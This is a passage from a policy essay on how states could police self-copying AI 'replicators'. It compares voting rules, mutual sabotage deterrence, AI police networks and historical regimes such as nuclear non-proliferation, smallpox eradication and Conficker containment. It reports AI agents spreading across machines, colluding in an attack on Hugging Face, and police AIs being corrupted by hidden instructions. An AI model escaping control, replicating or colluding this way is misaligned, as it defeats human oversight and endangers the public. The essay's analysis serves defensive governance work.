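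A more serious problem is that one of the enforcers may be the violator. The others can still probably detect the violation. If one of five inspectors is cheating, the other four have a 97% chance of finding the site within a year. But the enforcers also have to decide to act, and how much the cheater can interfere with that decision depends on the voting rule.

Suppose each of five enforcers has a 90% chance of supporting action against a real violation and a 5% chance per year of wanting to attack because of a false alarm. If their judgements are independent, the results are as follows.

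| Who has to agree | Chance of action against an outside violator | Chance of action if one of the five is the violator | Chance per year of attack on a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.999% | 99.99% | 23% |
| Any three | 99% | 95% | 0.1% |
| All five | 59% | 0 | Practically 0 |

If enforcement requires unanimity, a guilty member can always block it, while letting any member act alone makes a mistaken attack likely within a few years. A majority rule largely avoids both problems, but great powers seldom agree to let others outvote them on security. Scher and colleagues give each Executive Council member a veto because they don't expect the United States or China to join otherwise. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own site, leaving the other to rely on its spies and decide what action to risk alone.

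The number of members who must approve an action could depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Bombing a data centre by mistake could start a war, so it makes sense to require several members' votes. Deleting a program from an infected television box by mistake does little harm, so members could agree in advance that any of them may do it wherever a program matches the description of a known replicator. Baker and colleagues similarly advise requiring several parties' approval where a verification device can also be used for enforcement, such as by disabling a chip.

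Advance agreement would also make enforcement faster. Giving a host country 24 hours to admit inspectors is reasonable for a building full of chips. But in Palisade's demonstration, a small model moved through four machines in under three hours. At that pace it could pass through about 35 in a day, each in a different country. A real lineage would probably be slower, but a council that had to meet about each copy would almost certainly fall behind. The MIRI draft lets the head of the technical body change some limits immediately for 30 days if delay would be dangerous. Members could give a similar emergency power to teams that remove replicators.

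Falling hardware needs may be harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needed 16 H100s this year would need about five next year and less than one in three years. The technical body could keep lowering its limits, but each time it would have to watch more machines, eventually including ordinary computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven in one step.

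This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research. They argue that few people can advance the most powerful AI, perhaps 5,000 researchers at the top companies and a few hundred who really matter. They acknowledge that a project on a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, which would be much harder to find. The number of people to watch also becomes a worse guide to how hard the research is to police as AI systems do more of it.

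Restrictions on research would have to work for as long as the treaty lasted. Even if progress slowed to a third of its usual speed, the hardware needed would fall by two-thirds every three years, so a requirement of 16 H100s would drop below one after about eight years. Slower research gives defenders time to secure computers and laboratories, but by itself it doesn't reduce the hazard.

### Sabotage instead of votes

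If states don't trust a council to act, each could threaten to act on its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that discourages nuclear war.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state racing towards ASI loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. The rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project before it succeeds. They can bribe or blackmail insiders, corrupt the training data, attack the cooling system, or as a last resort bomb the data centre. Protecting the project against all of this would be extremely expensive. Building underground, for instance, would take several times as long, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. A state that expects sabotage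 has little reason to start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this situation and need only recognise it.

They are sceptical of treaties without force behind them, because states would want the capabilities a treaty banned and would suspect one another of cheating. They also think a project that sought a monopoly over advanced AI would provoke its rivals into attacking it. This is a practical objection to a single enforcer, because somebody has to build one while others can still stop them.

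MAIM resembles the first row of the voting table, since any state can act alone. It may catch violators whom a veto would protect, but a mistake or exaggerated fear can lead to an attack, and the target may hit back. Suppose states sabotage a rival's project once every five years on average, and each attack has a 2% chance of escalating into a major war. Over a century, the chance of such a war would be about 33%. These numbers are only illustrative, but small risks add up over repeated attacks, so sabotage has to be both rare and well contained to count as protection.

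Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate the danger of escalation and suggest ways to reduce it:

- States should make clear in advance which kinds of interference they would use and in what order, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war.
- They should develop better cyberattacks, which often leave little evidence and cause less diplomatic damage than missiles.
- They should build large data centres far from cities.
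- They should let rivals inspect their projects, perhaps using AI inspectors that report only whether the project complies, so that nobody attacks a data centre that is just running a consumer service.

They also mention off-switches that several states would control jointly. Measures like these could lower the 2% considerably, but they work best between governments that talk to each other and can tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. A treaty would mostly provide the same things, inspection and joint off-switches, so MAIM may lead to a treaty rather than replace one. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say the standoff should not go on for decades or become an indefinite stalemate.

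Sabotage is less useful against AI replicators. The threat works on governments because they have data centres to lose, and it could persuade a government to shut down a careless laboratory or stop sheltering a lineage. A lineage spread over thousands of strangers' computers has no headquarters to attack, and it may not respond to threats. MAIM also depends on AI projects being large and easy to find, and they will gradually become less so as hardware needs fall. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on preventing terrorists and other rogue actors from getting chips and weights, but it is too late to do this for weights that are already public.

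### Policing without a superior

A group can sometimes enforce rules on its own members without appointing a ruler. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that only the state could save a shared resource, either by managing it or by dividing it into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had preserved shared resources without either. Assadi mentions farmers who share land in Switzerland and Japan, farmers who share water in Spain and the Philippines, and fishers in Alanya who take turns at numbered fishing spots.

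The Alanya system needs no paid patrol, because a fisher who took someone else's spot would meet its rightful user that morning, and that person would have every reason to complain. With AI replicators, the nearest witness is usually the owner of an infected device, who may not notice anything and loses little by ignoring it, since most of the danger falls on the rest of the world. A similar system for replicators would have to change this, for instance by making internet providers liable for copies on their networks or by letting other networks disconnect them.

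The internet already has some of what a network of enforcers would need. Assadi points out that network operators agree on how to route traffic to one another although no central authority can force them to. Operators could also put pressure on providers who tolerate replicators, without a central authority, by refusing their traffic. But each operator that did this would lose customers and connections, so it might prefer to leave it to others.

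Biologists face a related puzzle in explaining how cooperative groups such as insect colonies survive when each member might do better by exploiting the rest. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (1995) proposed an answer in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*. In his model, members compete for shares of a common resource, and the more greedily they compete, the less the group produces. Members can also police the group, giving up part of their own success to suppress competition within it. Without policing, greed settles at 1 − *r*, where *r* is the members' genetic relatedness, so members restrain themselves more when they are more closely related. If full policing takes a fraction *c* of a member's success, policing begins to spread when *c* is less than 1 − *r*, provided that the members are at least slightly related.

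Group members with a relatedness of 0.25 will accept policing that reduces their success by up to 75%, while members with a relatedness of 0.9 will accept a reduction of at most 10%, because they already behave fairly well. Policing is therefore most worthwhile in groups whose members wouldn't cooperate otherwise. This is encouraging for rival states, which have little natural solidarity.

But Frank's model depends on there being many groups, so that those that police well produce more offspring and the habit spreads. Humanity is one group and can't rely on natural selection to replace a world that policed badly. People would have to choose to police, and each state would be tempted to leave the work to others. The model also deals with policing a group's own members, whereas a lineage of AI replicators is an outsider that doesn't depend on the group's success.

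AI systems might do the policing themselves. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) describes a "net" of many AIs that balance one another and together prevent any rogue AI from taking over the world. The paper presents this as an alternative to banning advanced AI or letting the first superintelligence prevent all others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) similarly considers institutions in which cooperating AIs restrain selfish ones.

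AI police could watch networks continuously and remove a copy within minutes, which would address the problem of speed. Policing could also take few resources. But power would stay divided only if the AIs remained independent. If all the police were copies of one model, they would share its blind spots, and a persuasive argument or hidden instruction that corrupted one could corrupt them all. They might also collude, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

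Separate companies or countries could train police AIs with different data and methods and put them under different owners. Competition among the police AIs also needs limits. If the ones that copied themselves fastest got the most computing power, natural selection would favour growth over policing, and the police AIs could become the kind of replicators they were meant to catch.

### Would a regime that worked be a singleton?

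If shared enforcement overcame all these difficulties, its members would use different detection methods and so rarely miss the same lineage. They could outvote a cheating member and act within hours. They would keep up as replicators needed less hardware, and no member could leave to shelter replicators. Such a regime would act as a unit in policing replicators for as long as it lasted, which is what the weaker version of the claim requires.

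A network of enforcers would not necessarily amount to a single enforcer. Each member could still lose to a coalition of the others, and in a network of five, any three could act over the objections of the other two. Nobody could resist the members while they stayed united, but the same is true of any alliance strong enough to defeat everyone outside it. The members could also disagree. If one of them tried to use the policing powers to take over the world, the others would still have their own forces to resist with, whereas nobody would be able to resist a single enforcer that tried the same thing.

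Whether the regime would be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense depends partly on how much else it controlled. Assadi writes that global governance organisations would become a world government if they could enforce their decisions directly. By that standard, a treaty body that could itself enter any country and remove replicators would be a world government. If the treaty body only told national governments where to look and they carried out the removals, the arrangement would be closer to coordination.

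The regime might drift from coordinating its members towards governing them. It would face pressure to monitor more computers as replicators came to need less hardware, to give a standing body more authority because replicators copy themselves quickly, and to restrict members' independence to keep them from withdrawing. Strong defences would reduce all three pressures, because if a missed lineage could do little harm, members could tolerate more gaps in monitoring, take longer to decide, and let a country leave.

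### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

Nothing close to such a regime existed by December 2026. Companies had mostly promised to police themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI (September 2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*

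On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Good auditors could help prevent escapes from the companies that signed, but they would have no authority over other developers or people who download open-weight models.

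Cooperation between the United States and China began with talks. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in late September, the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They did not even use the same name for the talks, which China's State Council called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

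The White House had given no starting date for the US-China communication channel for AI incidents, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement. It was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would disclose. On 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had launched the dialogue and were establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

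A warning channel could be useful against AI replicators even though it gives nobody the right to inspect or remove anything. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the victim raised the alarm before the agents' owner did. If a victim and an owner were in different countries, a quick warning might lead the owner to switch off its agents before they spread. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other internet resources would be a likely trigger. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other.

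Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that current US-China relations allow. China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to accept limits. He still saw some value in the dialogue as a way to build confidence and help each government understand the risks.

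## How well has shared enforcement worked against other hidden or spreading dangers?

People have been trying to suppress other dangers without a world enforcer for about eighty years, although the United States and China had barely begun to talk about AI incidents by December 2026. Secret nuclear and biological weapons programmes are hard to find, and some governments want them. Smallpox and computer worms copy themselves, but hardly anybody wants them. AI replicators could combine these problems, copying themselves while being hard to find and wanted by some governments. No past case resembles them closely, but each offers evidence about how such a danger is discovered, who can act against it, and how much of it remains decades later.

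### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States proposed putting the dangerous parts of atomic energy under one international body, which is probably the closest any government has come to proposing a single enforcer. The idea came from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the committee assumed that inspections alone would not be enough. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all the raw material for bombs and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant run by someone else would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess what its owner intended.

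Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, made it tougher. In his 14 June speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he insisted on swift and certain punishment that no country could veto. He thought there would be no time for long debates, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might make a bomb within 12 months.

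Even with these changes, the Authority would not have been a single enforcer. It would have had no army able to defeat a great power, so punishing one would have meant war between states. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, considered the quarrel over the veto meaningless because, if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the Security Council agreed. Acheson and Lilienthal's committee also wanted to spread the plants among countries, so that no state would gain a decisive advantage if the Authority collapsed.

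Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that every country destroy its atomic bombs within three months and punish its own violators under its own laws, with the veto left in place. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

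Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build an atomic bomb, and Gromyko was certain forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep their country's nuclear monopoly and expected it to last for years.

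Two further obstacles might have defeated even governments that were more willing to agree. First, control had to be introduced in stages, which would expose whoever gave something up first. Baruch wanted to start with a survey of Soviet uranium and have the United States surrender its bombs only at the end, so the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the plan. Second, inspection was dangerous because any search thorough enough to convince the Americans that there was no secret programme would also have shown them what to bomb.

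A state that opens its data centres to a rival's inspectors similarly risks revealing military secrets, which is one reason to prefer inspection devices that report only whether the owner complies. Searching television boxes for escaped copies would reveal fewer such secrets, but might expose a lot of private information about the boxes' owners.

The American monopoly also gave the United States four years to make itself the enforcer by force. Several generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, often a pacifist, called for threatening war. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States did not attack because the public was tired of war, the Soviet Union could have overrun much of Europe in response, and the Americans had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where to aim them. This is relevant to Herd's idea of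 a pivotal act because the United States had the decisive weapon first but lacked the knowledge to find its rival's facilities and the will to destroy them.

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons for later technologies such as AI, some of them encouraging. A shocking invention and a sense of crisis can turn proposals that normally sound naive into official policy, and technical experts can do much to shape them. But supporters have different motives and may drop the idea quickly, and negotiating can reduce a country's bargaining power. Secrecy and domestic politics also get in the way. Truman, for example, picked Baruch largely because Congress would accept him, and soon regretted it.

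Most of the differences Zaidi and Dafoe list between nuclear technology and AI make AI harder to control. Private companies develop AI, much of the knowledge is public, and it costs less to enter the field. Nuclear weapons also lose some of their appeal once a country is sure it can retaliate after any attack, while better AI may keep bringing an advantage with no obvious limit. But Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about each other than those of 1946 did. They also warn that the effort to control nuclear weapons was only one case, and that a single large shock could have changed its outcome.

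### Nuclear non-proliferation

After the plan to centralize nuclear weapons failed, governments settled for partial measures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities but doesn't own them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and to accept inspections, and the five that already had them promised to work towards disarmament. One lesson for AI in Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) is that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than this kind of partial, targeted enforcement.

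Nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than people had feared. In March 1963, President Kennedy said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 to 25 at some point in the 1970s (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). By January 2026 there were nine, with an estimated 12,187 warheads between them, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its yearbook.

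Many experts credit the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *50 Years Later* (2018). But the forecast may have been too gloomy, and countries had other reasons not to build nuclear weapons, such as the cost or the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. South Africa, Sweden, Brazil and Libya all gave up weapons or programmes, as Scientific American's *JFK, nuclear weapons and the 1963 Peace Speech* notes.

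If we count South Africa and date Israel's bomb to the late 1960s, six countries acquired nuclear weapons in the 25 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect and four in the 56 years since. The spread slowed from about one country every four years to one every 14. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and South Africa joined only after dismantling its bombs. North Korea is the only country that joined without nuclear weapons and later tested one, and it announced its withdrawal before testing.

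The world has survived gaining one new nuclear power every 14 years because warheads do not copy themselves and their owners can be deterred. If enforcers missed an AI lineage, it could keep growing, and there might be nobody to deter.

Inspectors can miss a secret nuclear programme, as they did in Iraq. Iraq belonged to the treaty, but the IAEA's inspectors checked only the nuclear material it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium on a large scale, partly at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly. Israel had bombed a reactor there in 1981, and some historians think the attack led Iraq to replace one visible target with several hidden ones.

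The IAEA improved its rules in response to this failure, which was discovered only because of a war. Under the Additional Protocol of 1997, a country declares much more, including its uranium mines and its factories for enrichment equipment. Inspectors may take swabs to look for traces of nuclear material, and visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but the agency can't compel the others to do so.

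Enforcers can also act on false suspicions. In 2003, the United States, Britain and several allies invaded Iraq without Security Council authorisation, partly because they believed it had revived its forbidden weapons programmes. The IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and the occupiers found none either. Such mistaken attacks become more likely when any enforcer can act alone.

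Inspectors found signs of North Korea's nuclear weapons program 14 years before its first bomb test, but other governments failed to stop it. In 1992, IAEA measurements suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. It refused a special inspection the next year, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments offered aid, signed a deal, imposed sanctions and considered air strikes, but a war could have killed enormous numbers of people in South Korea, and China did not want the North Korean government to collapse. According to SIPRI, North Korea now has around 60 warheads. Of all the cases, this one best supports the premise that detection is useless without irresistible force. The countries opposed to North Korea's bomb were far stronger than it was, but they were unwilling to accept the likely consequences of stopping it.

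A government sheltering a lineage might be able to deter interference in the same way. The lineage would be harder to detect than a nuclear programme, because a small replicator needs only one GPU. However, the government might not be able to control the lineage, which would give it a reason to cooperate that North Korea did not have.

The non-proliferation regime is also weakening. SIPRI reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. In May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. If the treaty stopped restraining countries, they could start acquiring nuclear weapons faster again.

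### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It created no inspectorate. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official sponsors, along with the United States and Britain. At about the same time it set up Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that secretly developed weapons from anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said it had employed more than 30,000 people.

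In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it from abroad, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. A field study in the early 1990s proved the leak by showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

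The other members of the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to send, so they learned the scale of the Soviet weapons programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and gave a detailed account. That was 17 years after the first countries signed the convention. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Baker and colleagues rank whistleblowers among the layers of verification available almost immediately, but the Biopreparat case suggests they can be very slow to come forward. If 30,000 people worked there for 15 years, there was one revealing defection in 450,000 person-years. At that rate, the average wait for a first defection from a secret laboratory with 100 staff would be 4,500 years. The estimate rests on a single event in a police state, and employees of a company in an open society can speak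 out far more safely. Still, it's a reason not to rely on whistleblowers alone, especially against a small team.

Inspectors might have struggled too, because the same fermentation tanks can produce vaccines or anthrax, just as the same AI chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. Negotiators worked for years on inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets. The convention still has no inspectors. Foreign experts never gained access to Russia's main military biological laboratories, so more than fifty years after the first countries signed, nobody outside Russia can be sure that the Soviet weapons programme ended.

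The convention seems to have discouraged many countries from developing biological weapons, and nobody is known to have caused a global disaster with one. But anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, so the Sverdlovsk outbreak ended by itself. A leak of something contagious, such as the smallpox that Biopreparat was also working on, might have kept spreading. An AI treaty that banned replicators without any means of checking would give governments similar opportunities to cheat, and an accident in a cheating government's laboratory could release a lineage that kept growing.

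### Smallpox

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated from the wild. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign against it, smallpox was infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year, and 31 countries had constant outbreaks. The last person to catch it naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977.

Rival powers worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, while an American, D. A. Henderson, ran it from Geneva. WHO could not enter a country without its government's consent. It could rely on persuasion because every government wanted to be rid of the disease, and none could keep it out for good while it survived elsewhere. National authorities sometimes used force on their own citizens, and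 vaccinators in parts of South Asia held people down to vaccinate them.

The smallpox campaign began with mass vaccination, but surveillance and containment became decisive. During an outbreak in Nigeria in late 1966, a team under the American doctor William Foege did not have enough vaccine for everyone, so it looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them, and the outbreak stopped. Surveillance was still poor worldwide in 1967, when governments reported about 130,000 cases, probably only around 1% of the total. Later, Indian health workers searched house to house across the country, and officials paid rewards to people who reported a case.

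This worked because containment pushed *R*, the average number of people each case infects, below 1. If each infected person would otherwise infect five others, containment has to prevent more than 80% of those infections for the outbreak to shrink. Preventing 85% reduces *R* to 0.75, and an outbreak of 1,000 cases then dies out after about 24 rounds of infection, which takes about a year if rounds are roughly two weeks apart.

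Smallpox was unusually easy to find and stop. Victims had an unmistakable rash, and they rarely infected anyone before they felt ill. The virus lived in no other animal and changed so slowly that a vaccine descended from an eighteenth-century one still worked. Malaria was much harder to stop, and WHO gave up its attempt at worldwide eradication in 1969, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to insecticides and parasites to drugs. An AI lineage that varied under pressure would be more like malaria in this respect. Unlike a virus, it might also hide on purpose, and it might copy itself in an hour, whereas smallpox took about two weeks to pass from one person to the next.

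Smallpox remained a risk after it stopped spreading in the wild because laboratories still held the virus. In August 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught the disease in a building where scientists kept the virus. She died the following month, and nobody has firmly established how it reached her. Health officials isolated and vaccinated her contacts, and only her mother became infected. Dozens of laboratories had held samples during the eradication campaign. By the mid-1980s, governments had agreed to reduce these to two, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. WHO still inspects both.

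In 2014, however, workers at a US government research campus found forgotten smallpox vials from the 1950s, some containing live virus. A few years later, Canadian researchers rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA fragments ordered by mail, for about $100,000. Someone could probably rebuild smallpox in a similar way.

The world has kept smallpox from returning for nearly fifty years, and continuing to do so depends on guarding the two known stocks, finding any unknown ones and monitoring orders to DNA companies. With open-weight models, the equivalent of the Birmingham laboratory accident could happen in anyone's home.

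### Conficker

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, are the closest technical relatives of AI replicators. Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, but many owners had not installed the fix. By some estimates, it infected 15 million computers at its peak (Schwartz, 2011, *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm*). Infected machines regularly tried to contact a changing list of internet addresses where the worm's makers could leave new instructions, which would have given them control of millions of computers.

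About two dozen companies, universities and institutes set up the Conficker Working Group to contain the Conficker worm, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*. No government led the response. The group's members worked out which addresses the worm would contact and registered or blocked them in advance. The worm's makers then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day instead of 250, spread over more than 100 countries' domains. The volunteers persuaded the organisations running those domains to block the addresses too. ICANN (2010), which coordinates the internet's naming system, reports nearly a year of containment work.

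Schwartz reports that the Conficker Working Group considered its biggest achievement to be keeping Conficker's makers from gaining control of their network. One person interviewed for an official review described the US government's part in the effort as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge" (Route Fifty (2011)). Nobody ever publicly identified the makers, which the group regarded as a major failure, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*.

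Cleaning the infected machines went much worse. In spring 2010, more than six million were still infected, according to Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker*. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) still counted nearly a million six years after the group had cut the worm off from its makers. The counts may have used different methods, but together they suggest that infections halved about every two years. At that pace, the last one would disappear in the 2050s. Asghari thought the remaining machines might stay infected forever, according to Slashdot's *Cleaning Up Botnets Takes Years, May Never Be Completed*.

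Australia, Germany and Ireland had national programmes to help owners clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no evidence that these had any effect (The Register, 2015). Differences between countries had more to do with how developed their computing was and how much unlicensed software people used. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers may have decided a worm nobody controlled wasn't worth the trouble. But neglected machines attract other infections, and about 284,000 of them also carried GameOver Zeus, which criminals had used to steal banking details.

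This experience gives little hope of removing every copy of a lineage, and some hope of making the remaining copies harmless. Volunteers who could not overrule anybody kept Conficker harmless for years, because the worm needed outside instructions to do much damage. But an AI replicator makes its decisions on the infected machine, so cutting it off from its maker would not disarm it.

Conficker also did not redesign itself. According to the Honeynet Project, a network of security researchers, later versions blocked connections to security companies, but people wrote those versions, and each took weeks or months to appear. A capable lineage of AI replicators might make such changes itself within hours. But defenders would presumably try harder against a replicator that was still dangerous than against a worm that had gone quiet.

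### What a few decades can prove

The oldest of these records is about eighty years long, which is too short to show that any regime is indefinitely reliable. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is constant at *h*, the chance of *N* years without one is (1 − *h*)*ᴺ*. We can use this to find the largest *h* that would still leave a 5% chance of a record as quiet as the one we have.

| Quiet record | Years by 2026 | Highest yearly risk that fits it |
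|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapon used in war since 1945 | 81 | 3.6% |
| No known smallpox infection since 1978 | 48 | 6.1% |
| No irreparable damage from a worm since the first major one, in 1988 | 38 | 7.6% |

All three records also fit a yearly risk of zero. Ruling out a risk of 0.1% a year this way would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. The records are biased too, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it.

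It is more informative to know whether the danger is falling, and why, than how many years have passed without an incident. Governments cut the number of laboratories with smallpox from dozens to two, which surely reduced the chance of an accident, but cheaper DNA synthesis now raises the risk. Conficker infections kept falling mostly because people replaced old computers. Replacing a computer would also remove an AI lineage from it, but the new one could probably run a stronger model.

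No case shows a single enforcer doing better than shared enforcement, because there has never been a single enforcer. The nearest substitute is a government inside its own borders, where it can normally overpower anybody. Britain could have closed the Birmingham laboratory at any time, but the virus still got out, and more force would not have helped unless somebody had noticed the danger. Germany could have made owners clean their computers, but it did not think Conficker justified that much coercion. The Soviet Union in 1946 and North Korea after 1993 are different, because other governments knew roughly what they wanted to prevent but would not risk a war to prevent it. An enforcer that nobody could resist would have had its clearest advantage in those two cases, against a state determined to keep what was forbidden.

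## What are the dangers of a single global enforcer, and of having none?

A body that can overrule a determined government can also overrule everyone else. Bostrom warns about bad singletons partly because nothing outside a singleton could correct it.

Other countries limit the damage when a single state goes bad today. Its rivals may overtake it, invade it or intervene. Some of its people can leave, foreign discoveries eventually reach it, and its reformers can point to happier countries. A bad singleton would face none of these limits. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, the law professor Ilya Somin puts most weight on emigration, because people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". He also thinks voters, who already know too little about their national governments, would supervise a world government even less well.

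These objections apply most strongly to a government that runs everything. If an enforcer policed only AI replicators, countries could still compete over taxes, schools and laws, and people could still move between them. But no other body could hold the enforcer to that limit.

### Why totalitarian rule has not lasted

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered how long a totalitarian government could last. A totalitarian regime tries to control nearly every part of life, whereas an ordinary dictatorship mostly wants to stay in power. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, with no serious threat from inside. Their successors softened the regimes. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands.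 Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

Caplan argues that these systems changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep accepting the sacrifices the systems required, mostly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. He rejects the common explanation that the systems changed because they didn't work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

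A totalitarian state can keep its future leaders loyal by closing its borders, but then it stops learning from other countries and eventually becomes weak enough for them to conquer. A totalitarian world government could stagnate indefinitely without being conquered, and its officials would have no better society to compare it with. Caplan thinks a few totalitarian states dividing the world between them, as in Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the regimes of the twentieth century. Five independent enforcers would therefore protect freedom only if at least one of them remained free.

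Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of countries didn't fall, and 25% if it fell to one. He admits that the numbers are guesses, but they show how much he thinks the risk depends on whether other countries exist.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Stable totalitarianism* that a lasting totalitarian regime is unlikely because it would have to complete several unlikely steps, including dominating a large part of the world and then entrenching itself. If the first step had a 5% chance and the second a 20% chance, the overall chance would be only 1%. But building a single global enforcer would deliberately complete the first step, so anyone who captured it would need to complete only the second, which has a 20% chance in this example.

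Caplan also worries that exaggerated fears of doom could be used to justify a world government. He thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that people underrate moderation and inaction. But he accepts that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. His warning is therefore strongest if the yearly risk from replicators is small or falling.

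### How AI could make rule permanent

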